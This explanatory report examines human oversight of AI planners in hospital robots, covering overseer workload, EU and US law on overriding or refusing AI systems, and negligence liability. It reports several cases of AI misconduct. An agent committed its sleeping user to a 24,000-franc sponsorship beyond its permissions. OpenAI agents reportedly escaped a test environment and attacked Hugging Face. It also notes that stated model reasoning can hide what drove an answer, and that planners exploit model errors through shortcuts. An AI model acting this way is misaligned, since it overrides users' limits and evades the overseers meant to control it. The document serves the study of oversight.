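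Who oversees the system may matter too. In the takeover study *Highly automated driving*, working memory best predicted whether drivers avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. The hospital could test its own staff with a set-up like the one in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), where a person who also has to count medicines decides whether a robot makes each delivery alone or under remote control. Steering the robot takes time away from counting, much as intervening on a busy ward would take time away from other work.

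### How many robots one person can watch

Suppose each hospital robot asks for help once every two hours on average, at random and independently of the others, and each request takes the overseer three minutes. While the overseer deals with one robot, each of the others has an average of 0.025 requests. With $N$ robots, the chance that at least one more request arrives in those three minutes is

$$1 - e^{-0.025(N-1)}$$

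Over an eight-hour shift, ignoring the extra delay when requests queue, this gives:

| Robots | Share of the shift spent on requests | Chance that a second request overlaps | Overlaps per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 25% | 20% | 8 |
| 20 | 50% | 38% | 30 |
| 29 | 72.5% | 50% | 58 |

With three robots, the chance of at least one overlap during the shift is about 45%. With four it is about 70%, so one person can watch at most three before an overlap becomes more likely than not. An overseer of ten robots would be idle three quarters of the time and still face about eight overlaps, which a manager would miss by looking only at how busy the overseer was.

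The hospital could run more than three robots per person if each one stops in a safe place while it waits, because overlapping requests would then be harmless. It could not do so if it relies on the overseer to prevent collisions. The calculation also assumes that requests are independent. A broken lift could make every robot request help at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars.

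Measurements from robot training give similar workloads. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed how long a person spent helping one robot on each of four tasks and estimated that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The paper notes that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once. If alerts came at random, each would have about a 7% to 24% chance of overlapping another.

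Supervisors can manage the load by dividing the work. In *HELP* (2026), another robot-training system, two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor, watching the robots and resetting them. The other takes remote control only when the first person or a predictive model signals a need for it, so the person driving a robot does not have to watch the other eleven. In the hospital, a ward porter could do the floor job.

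All of this concerns robots that ask for help. An overseer who divides attention equally among ten screens watches each one a tenth of the time, and would probably miss a two-second hazard on one of them.

### Overseers of planners that use world models

A planner with a world model can show an overseer a picture or video of what it expects to happen. This could help the overseer reject a bad plan before the robot moves. It could also make a wrong forecast more convincing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that realistic outputs can induce automation bias, but cites only a 1997 paper as support. No published experiment appears to have tested whether overseers trust a plan more when the predicted scene looks real.

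*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) concludes that a world model's visual quality is a poor guide to how well it can plan. An overseer who judges a plan by how lifelike the video looks could therefore be misled. The paper proposes a certificate that shows when a model is reliable enough for planning. The overseer's screen could display this certificate, and the cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people might use it.

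A video may also leave out the reason for the robot's choice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites evidence that a language model's stated reasoning can omit what drove its answer. A similar problem arises when a planner works with an internal state and the video is only a translation of that state. The overseer could approve a plan because the video shows a clear corridor, while the planner's score depended on something else.

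Comparing the forecast with what happens next may be more useful than judging the forecast by how it looks. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) found that differences between predicted and actual scenes often matched real task errors, such as a failed grasp or a blocked movement. A robot could alert the overseer when the difference grew too large. The alert would have come too late for the nurse, whose arrival was the first difference, but it could catch a robot slipping on a wet floor.

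Researchers could test whether realistic scenes mislead overseers by showing them the same good and bad plans either as lifelike video or as a plain map that marks the areas the sensors cannot see. They would need to count both the bad plans overseers approved and the good plans they rejected, because otherwise a display that made overseers reject everything would look like an improvement.

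## Legal rights to override or refuse an AI system

An overseer who notices a bad plan may have no stop button, or hospital rules may allow only the shift manager to press it. An overseer who is allowed to press it may still hold back after seeing a colleague lose a job over late deliveries. Each of these problems needs a different law, though people describe all of them as the lack of a "right to override".

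### What a right to override can mean

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld showed that lawyers use the word "right" for four different relations between two parties.

| Relation | What the holder has | What the other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone owes the holder an act or a restraint | A duty | The robotics company must build a stop control |
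| Liberty | No duty to do otherwise | No claim that the holder do otherwise | The pharmacist need not follow the delivery order that the software suggests |
| Power | A decision that changes what others may or must do | A position that the decision can change | The overseer can take a robot out of service, and staff may then no longer send it out |
| Immunity | A position that the other party cannot change | No power to change it | The hospital cannot validly dismiss the overseer for stopping a robot |

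The legal power to override an AI system is different from the physical ability to do so. A visitor can stop a robot by pressing its red button without having any legal power over it, and a manager with the power to ground the whole fleet may have no working link to the robots.

Protection from punishment can be an immunity or a claim. In Germany, dismissal as punishment for lawfully using a right is void, so the worker's job continues. In most of the United States, such a dismissal takes effect, and the worker has to seek reinstatement or back pay.

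An overseer who is allowed to stop a robot may also leave it running, unless they have a duty to intervene. In *Lunsford v. Board of Nurse Examiners* (1983), a Texas court upheld the suspension of a nurse who, on a doctor's instruction, sent a man with chest pains to a hospital 24 miles away. The man died on the way. The court held that the nurse's licence carried a duty to the patient that neither the doctor's order nor hospital policy could remove. A nurse who followed a machine's bad advice would probably also be held responsible.

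American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, but they also give the pilot final authority over it and allow the pilot to break other flight rules in an emergency. A rule that imposed only the responsibility would punish overseers who had no way to act.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the controls built into a high-risk system, and Article 26 covers the people who use those controls. Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must let overseers decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A robot that always stops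 immediately, even in the path of a stretcher, might not meet that requirement.

The EU AI Act requires providers to enable human oversight, but it does not give the overseer a right to sue a provider that fails to do so. In Hohfeld's terms, the provider has a duty but the overseer has no matching claim. An overseer whose screen has no stop button can complain to a public authority, which enforces the duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Providers must enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the maker of a slow cleaning robot could argue for fewer controls.

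Baum and colleagues think their method of oversight, writing limits in advance, is arguably in line with Article 14. The article's wording partly supports them because it allows measures that the deployer carries out. But it also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, so written limits can supplement a stop control but not replace it.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that deploys robots would therefore have to give their overseer the authority to stop them. The article does not protect the overseer from dismissal for using that authority.

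Article 26 also requires the organisation deploying the system to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Several near misses beside parked beds could be reason enough. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the article does not give workers a right to refuse it.

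None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| System | Date on which the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market | When their design changes significantly |
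| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. The exemption for existing systems also covers later units of the same design, so a company that lawfully sells one surgical robot before August 2028 can keep selling identical robots afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A company that retrains the robot's world model after that date will have to decide whether it has changed the design significantly, and the Omnibus does not mention retraining.

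### Why robots fall under machinery law

The hospital's delivery robot is probably machinery, not a medical device. Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the Omnibus exempts machinery from nearly all of them, including Articles 14 and 26. It also requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EU vehicle law already had this arrangement, so the AI Act's oversight rules do not apply directly to most physical systems that plan with world models.

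*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, describes the protection as relocated, which is true of the maker's duties but not the buyer's. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include Article 14 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but not Article 26. A hospital that buys a delivery robot therefore has no duty under either regulation to appoint a competent overseer with authority to stop it, whereas a hospital that buys a high-risk surgical robot will have one from August 2028. General workplace safety law fills part of the gap by requiring employers to provide safe equipment and train the staff who use it.

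The robotics company might also argue that its planner is not high-risk because it only makes deliveries more efficient. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exclusion seems not to cover a planner that can drive a robot into a nurse. The company's better argument is that a separate laser-triggered brake performs the safety function, because only products that need an outside safety assessment count as high-risk.

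The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that has a very similar rule on emergency stops. Machines must have at least one emergency stop device that people can identify, see and reach quickly, unless a device would not reduce the risk. The device must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. It must work in every operating mode and serve as a backup to other safeguards rather than a replacement for them. A robotics company therefore could not justify moving a robot quickly past a blind spot on the ground that the robot has an emergency stop button.

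The regulation adds a rule for mobile machines that run without constant human control. A remote supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine, stop and restart it, and move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine travels and works, directly or through a camera, and the machine must alert the supervisor to present or impending danger. If this supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to run.

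This rule is stronger than Article 14 for the hospital because it specifies what the control room must have. A ceiling camera that showed the nurse behind the bed would help meet it. But the rule does not limit how many robots one supervisor may watch, and the overseer in the hospital was looking at another robot.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI yet, although the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full. Until those standards exist, manufacturers have to work out what "complete and accurate" information for a supervisor means when a planner's internal state is a string of numbers.

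### Decisions about a particular person

Other laws protect the people a decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. An organisation that breaks the rule may have to pay compensation and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

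Courts have looked at what the human actually does. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same year, a Dutch appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic.

Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that use personal data, so it gives little protection to people a system fails to detect. It would not have helped the nurse, because the robot had no data about the nurse.

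In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a separate package on data rules. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a paper by the digital-rights campaign network EDRi, argued that the change would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

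The proposed rewrite of Article 22 has met resistance. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that a draft by two European Parliament committees also largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks could begin only once the Parliament had settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 remains law in the meantime and will probably survive in much the same form.

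The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also ask the platform to explain and review important automated decisions, and it must reply to a review request within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

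The directive also requires platforms to give their own overseers the authority to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising overseers for doing their job. The AI Act gives overseers the authority to override but not this protection, which seems a serious omission, since an overseer of robots is just as likely to come into conflict with a manager who wants deliveries on time.

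Several US states reserve certain health decisions for people, which gives patients a claim to a clinician's judgement. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may not let an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent clinician must decide. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such a denial personally before the insurer issues it. Illinois went further for psychotherapy in 2025 and barred AI from making independent treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. State regulators enforce these laws.

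These rules all assume that the decision can wait for a signature or that someone can reverse it later. An insurer can hold back a denial for a day, and a platform can reopen an account. The robot in the earlier example had 1.25 seconds to begin braking, which is too little time for a person to approve the decision, and an injury such as a broken wrist can't be reversed.

### Who may refuse

Refusal can work earlier than review, because a person can decline to use a machine or to be near it before it does anything. The strength of the right depends on who is refusing:

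| Who refuses | Against whom | Remedy for a breach | Effective against a fast machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker in danger | The employer | Reinstatement, back pay or compensation | Only if the worker knows of the danger beforehand |
| Workers acting together | The employer | Arbitration, or a court order to stop using the machine | Yes, if they agree limits before it arrives |
| A nurse or doctor | The employer | Damages and reinstatement, in some places | For a recommendation, but rarely for a moving robot |
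| A person subject to an automated decision | The organisation that decides | Human review or compensation | Only if the decision can wait |
| A bystander | The machine's owner or operator | Usually compensation after an injury | Only by moving away or stopping the machine |

US federal rules protect a worker who refuses a task out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, if the worker has no reasonable alternative and there is no time to call in the authorities. The worker must also have asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers refused to step onto a mesh screen about 20 feet above a factory floor because a colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks before. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The Supreme Court upheld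 the rule that protected them.

A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, which alone can sue under that law. Hospital staff who objected to the robots would have difficulty meeting the condition that there be no time to call an inspector, because robots that pass the same beds every day are a lasting hazard. American labour law separately protects many private-sector employees who walk out together over unsafe conditions, even without a union.

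EU law protects workers who leave their post in the face of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Their employer may not put them at a disadvantage for it.

Collective rights suit robots better because workers can use them before the robots arrive. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, an elected body of employees, before it introduces technical devices that can monitor staff, which probably include robots with cameras. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. If the employer bypasses the council, the council can ask a court to stop the use of the device. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts gained a similar power through their 2018 master agreement with port employers, which barred terminals and equipment that work without human interaction.

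*Nurses and doctors.* Clinicians are usually free to reject a machine's advice because their licence requires them to use their own judgement. Their protection from retaliation by an employer is less certain. Under Texas law, a nurse who believes that an assignment would breach a duty to a patient can ask for a review by other nurses. The employer may not punish a request made in good faith, and a nurse who is punished can sue for damages and reinstatement. A nurse could use this procedure to object to a system that recommends drug doses. It would be harder to use against a robot that only carries the drugs, since the nurse takes no part in what the robot does.

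A patient can refuse a treatment, but a visitor to the hospital has no general right to refuse the presence of robots. The visitor's main legal protection is the duty of the hospital and the robot's maker to avoid causing injury. German civil law also lets a person damage someone else's property to avert a danger that the property creates, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. Under this rule, a visitor could lawfully kick over a robot that was about to hit a child.

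Public authorities can refuse an AI system on behalf of bystanders. In December 2021 Toronto's city council barred delivery robots from its pavements, partly out of concern for disabled pedestrians. Such a ban protects people who would never have had a chance to object, but it takes the service away from everyone who wants it.

### The nurse, the overseer and the patient

Suppose the hospital is in the EU and the delivery robot counts as machinery. On the day of the collision, none of the nurse's rights could prevent the injury. The nurse has not seen the robot, so cannot press its emergency stop, and cannot use the right to leave a dangerous place without knowing about the danger. The nurse's rights could help weeks earlier, through safety representatives who could insist on a speed limit beside parked beds.

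The overseer has a stronger legal position. The Machinery Regulation requires supervisory controls, and EU workplace law also lets workers take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others when they cannot reach their superior. The employer may not put them at a disadvantage for doing so unless they acted carelessly. This rule would protect an overseer who stopped a robot to save the nurse.

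Needless stops are a harder case. On the figures used earlier, an overseer of a very good machine may make 20 of them for every collision prevented. The EU directive protects action "in the event of" serious danger, so it might not protect an overseer when there turned out to be none. British law protects a worker who reasonably believed that the danger was serious and imminent. The British wording is better for robots, because an overseer with a second to decide cannot first check whether someone is behind the bed. A hospital could adopt the same standard in its own contracts.

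A patient can refuse a medicine but cannot refuse to have a robot deliver it. If software ranked patients for delivery by the urgency of their condition and the pharmacist followed the list, Article 22 of the GDPR might apply, because a late medicine can seriously harm a patient. The software would also be using health data, for which Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient would then have a stronger claim to a human decision about the order of deliveries than about the robot's speed.

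### Is there a case for a general right to a human decision?

Supporters of a general right argue that a person can listen to an objection, give reasons and make an exception that nobody foresaw. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add an argument about equality, that in a democracy those who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgement. A machine does not meet this condition because it could not stand trial, as a human judge could. Their argument applies even if the machine is more accurate.

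Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision-maker in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes mainly about state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare. He concludes that none of four possible justifications supports a right that applies everywhere: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harmful effects on others. Human decision-makers can also be inaccurate, biased and unable to explain themselves. He instead proposes a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of accuracy, fairness and due process.

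The two sides disagree most about whether a human decision has value apart from its result. This matters a great deal in a bail hearing, where the defendant has a case to argue. But the nurse in the corridor only wants the robot to slow down. A right to have a person decide each braking movement would make the nurse less safe, because the person would be too slow.

Huq's alternative fits the corridor case better, but a court would have to define calibration carefully. Planners tend to select plans whose risks the model underestimates, so the right would have to require calibration on the plans the robot carries out, with separate figures for rare hazards such as people behind beds. Without an adequate benchmark, a claimant would struggle to prove a breach.

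People can still make the decisions that allow time for thought, such as whether to use robots on a ward and how fast they may go. Machinery law already reserves one such decision for people, because releasing the button after an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Someone therefore has to decide that the corridor is safe before the machine moves again.

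## Liability for carelessness

To win a negligence claim, the nurse with the broken wrist must show that a person or company failed to take reasonable care. Nobody can sue the robot, because the law treats it as property. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a Washington panel on rogue AI agents in October 2026, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Because workers' compensation may rule out a suit against the hospital, the likely defendants are the robotics company and the software firm.

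According to Keith, a claimant generally has to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions (breach), an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Courts also limit liability to harm of a foreseeable kind. A planner makes most of these harder to prove.

### Duty

A company that puts a moving machine among people owes them a duty of care, whether or not they bought the machine. New York's highest court established this for cars in 1916, when it let a driver sue Buick over a collapsed wooden wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The robotics company would therefore struggle to deny that it owed the nurse a duty of care.

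The software firm has a better argument. It licensed out a general model and may never have heard of the hospital. The nurse's lawyer would reply that the firm knew customers would put the model into machines that move among people. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case over a teenager's suicide, offers that reply some support. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*). The court ruled only that the claim could proceed, not that Google was liable.

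### Breach and the Hand test

The robot's planner selected the full-speed route past the bed from thousands of candidates, and nobody at the robotics company chose it. The nurse's lawyer therefore has to find the carelessness in an earlier decision, such as leaving out a speed limit beside parked beds or selling the robot without testing it around people its sensors could not see.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of whether care was due in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Let $B$ be the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is careless when

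$$B < P \times L$$

If the precaution only reduces the risk, $P$ is the size of the reduction.

Slowing the hospital robot from 1.5 to 1 metre per second beside 30 parked beds adds a minute to each trip. Suppose that minute costs 20 cents in robot and staff time, and a collision does $40,000 of harm. Due care then requires the lower speed if it prevents more than one collision per 200,000 trips. At 100 trips a day, 200,000 trips take about five and a half years, so the hospital should slow the robot if doing so would prevent even one such collision every five years.

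The world model is a poor source for $P$, because planners favour plans whose risk the model underestimates. If the model predicts one collision in 400,000 trips and the true rate is one in 100,000, the speed limit appears to cost more than the harm it would prevent, although it would actually prevent twice as much harm as it costs.

The Hand test is limited because it requires a monetary value for a broken wrist and weighs the hospital's saved minutes against an injury to somebody else. American judges more often ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done. But the arithmetic helps show which facts matter, and a company that never estimated $P$ will find it hard to explain why it left out an inexpensive precaution.

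### Care in validating a world model

No adequate benchmark exists for world models in safety-critical use, so a court would have to decide what counts as careful testing based on what the tests cost and what they could reveal.

Waiting for accidents in ordinary use is a slow way to estimate the collision rate. If the true rate is $p$ per trip, the chance of $n$ trips without a collision is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200,000, the company needs about 600,000 trips without a collision, which would take more than 16 years at one hospital.

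Staged tests are much cheaper. Suppose the company pushes a dummy out from behind a bed 500 times, for $10,000. If it has sold robots to 200 hospitals and the robots make about 7.3 million trips a year, one collision in 200,000 trips means about 36 injuries and $1.5 million of harm a year. Under the Hand test, due care would require the dummy trials even if they had only a small chance of leading to a fix.

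The evidence on how planners fail suggests what else a careful company would do:

- test the plans that the planner actually picks, not only a general sample
- test the compressed version of the model that runs on the robot
- use a test environment that did not also train the system
- report rare hazards, such as hidden people, separately from the overall result
- retrain or add limits when a test fails

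The nurse may be unable to discover which of these steps the company skipped. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could reach a jury without proving the particular mistake. That would help the nurse show that something went wrong, but it would help less in showing whether the software firm or the robotics company was to blame, since each would point to the other's part of the system.

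### Causation

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened even if the defendant had taken care. For a missing speed limit, an expert can often calculate the answer. Suppose the nurse steps out one metre ahead of the robot, whose automatic brake reacts in 0.2 seconds and then slows it at 1 metre per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.43 metres to stop and hits the nurse. With a limit of 1 metre per second, it would need 0.7 metres and would stop in time, so the missing limit caused the injury.

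If the nurse steps out only 0.4 metres ahead, the robot hits the nurse even with the speed limit, at about 0.8 metres per second instead of 1.4. The company could then argue that it owes damages only for the extra harm caused by the faster impact.

A skipped test is harder to connect to the injury. The nurse has to show both that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have changed the robot. If the first is 70% likely, and the second is 70% likely given the first, the chance of both is 49%, just below the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

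When several careless companies cause one injury that nobody can divide between them, many courts hold each liable for the full amount and let them settle the shares among themselves. This rule helps the nurse if both companies were careless, but normally not if only one was and the records do not show which.

### Foreseeing a kind of plan

Whether the collision was foreseeable depends on how specifically the court describes it. A useful description is that a delivery robot that treats unseen space as empty will eventually encounter someone stepping out of that space. A description that included the particular bed, speed and morning would be too narrow, because nobody could have predicted those details. It would be too broad to say only that machines sometimes hurt people, since every accident would then be foreseeable.

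Courts have long judged foreseeability at this middle level. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords allowed his claim.

Hilbert applies the same idea to machine learning. Liability requires only that someone's deliberate decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk, not that anyone intended the specific output. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often answer that they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on harm done by AI agents, Yao (2026) credits Lior with the reply that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when single instances are not. Yao accepts that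 this can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide the fault. For example, both the robotics company and the hospital could foresee that a nurse might be behind a bed.

A planner's foreseeable failures include more than collisions. Because planners exploit errors in their world models, an engineer should expect some plans to be bad in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Suppose the robot finds that bumping a ward door opens it faster than waiting for the sensor, and the door traps a patient's hand. A robotics company that rewarded speed and set no penalty for bumping doors could foresee that kind of shortcut. The hospital probably could not, unless staff had already seen the robot do it.

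The planner's forecasts may serve as evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's predictive processing as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. If the robot's log contains a forecast of the collision and the planner chose the route anyway, the log is strong evidence that someone set the penalty for a collision too low. A forecast of a clear corridor proves much less. It shows that the model missed the nurse, but the people who built and tested the model may still have had good reason to expect hidden pedestrians.

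### Damage

The nurse can easily prove the last element, since negligence law clearly covers a broken wrist. A near miss gives nobody a claim, however careless the planning. People often cannot recover compensation under negligence law for purely financial loss, which is the usual harm from software agents. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

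### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao's framework divides fault by asking how a person and an AI system shared the planning. It is about language-model agents, and Yao takes its main ideas from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained intentional action in terms of plans that fit together and stay stable over time. Yao matches each kind of interaction to an older doctrine:

| Interaction | Older doctrine | Who tends to be liable |
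|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person controls each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: a person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | The control test, which separates employees from independent contractors | The developer or deployer, if the user did not control or approve the harmful means |
| Joint planning: the AI advises and a person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who failed to check, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
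| Autonomous drift: the AI takes up an aim that nobody gave it | "Frolic and detour", under which an employer does not answer for an employee who has abandoned the job | The developer, under strict product liability |

One accident can pass through several of these stages, so Yao classifies the harmful step, using the system's log.

The Davos case shows the method at work. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would put four questions to the log:

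1. Did a person set an overall goal? Yes, access to Davos.
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Yes, since buying a sponsorship is a way of getting in.
3. Was the act within the agent's permissions? The request covered meetings and a speaking slot, and a general request of that kind should not authorise a five-figure payment.
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking? Yes, because it made a large financial commitment while its user was asleep.

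Under the second answer, this is joint planning rather than drift, so the control test applies. Heyneman chose the goal but not the contacts, the negotiating position or the terms. If the agent could agree to payments with no spending cap or confirmation step, Yao would place liability on the developer, tool provider or deployer. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, his own share of the fault would reduce what he could recover.

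Even then he would have trouble collecting damages, because his loss was purely financial and he did get to attend the event. The organisers' claim against him is a separate matter of contract law, where American statutes recognise agreements made by "electronic agents" that no person reviewed at the time.

The hospital collision is also joint planning under the same test, because the pharmacist set the goal and the robot drove past the bed to achieve that goal. The pharmacist would owe nothing, and the claim would instead be against the companies that built the robot or the hospital that ran it. Drift should be rare in a robot with a fixed cost function, because even a strange route is a way of delivering medicine.

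Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers that would require an agent to ask before any high-risk action, show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. For a robot, the first requirement would have to apply when someone approves a route or sets a speed limit. The others are easier to apply to robots. For example, the control-room screen can mark areas that the sensors cannot see, and the robot can slow down when events stop matching its forecast.

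The control test has a gap when the contractor is a machine. Someone injured by a careless human contractor can sue the contractor, but an AI agent has no money, so excusing the user does not by itself settle who should pay. Yao fills the gap with a separate and more contestable argument, comparing the developer to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. The framework is also better at distinguishing users from developers than one developer from another, and the nurse's case depends on the second distinction. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against judicial outcomes, and that people may get used to clicking through confirmation requests.

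### The robot as an employee

Under vicarious liability, the hospital would have to pay if a human porter carelessly pushed a trolley into a visitor. Some lawyers want to treat AI systems the same way, so that claimants would not have to identify a careless engineer.

The rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs is hard to apply to robots, because a court must first find that there was a wrong. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) points out that this can depend on the employee's intentions, and a robot has no intentions of the ordinary kind. A court could instead ask whether a human porter who made the same movement would have been careless. A porter who rushed past a bed without being able to see behind it probably would have been. The comparison works less well when the robot fails in a way no porter would, for example by misreading a shiny floor.

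The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI programs "risky agents without intentions". In a 2024 post on Oxford Law Blogs, they argue that the law should hold the people and organisations that use these programs to objective standards such as reasonable care or strict liability. Nobody would then need to decide what the program meant to do.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to diagnose problems. Someone who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website may not know what it is doing, whether it has authority to do it, or whether it is loyal. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that they will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The hospital faces versions of all three problems. It cannot read the robot's internal state,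 the instruction "deliver the medicines" does not specify which shortcuts are forbidden, and a planner that avoids the corridor with a camera is in effect disloyal.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to software. They think software can be easier to monitor than a person, and they treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Much of the prevention would come from APIs, the interfaces through which programs request services from each other. A shop's interface, for example, can refuse an agent's absurd order. They would also have developers include the duty of loyalty, which human agents owe, among the values they train into their models.

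Trust in software boundaries looks less justified since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls. A corridor also has no interface that could refuse a robot's command, and the nearest equivalent is a separate brake with its own sensors.

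### Conduct that counts as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without believing that it has a mind, just as they attribute intent to corporations. They propose five factors, which fit the hospital robot unevenly:

- **Autonomy and initiative.** The robot chooses its own route and speed, so this factor is present.
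- **Goal persistence.** It replans around obstacles until it delivers the medicine.
- **Inducement of reliance.** This is weak, since the nurse was not relying on the robot, although staff who see it stop for them every day may come to.
- **Opacity.** Nobody can directly read the string of numbers from which it plans.
- **Deployment context.** A hospital is full of vulnerable people, which lowers the threshold.

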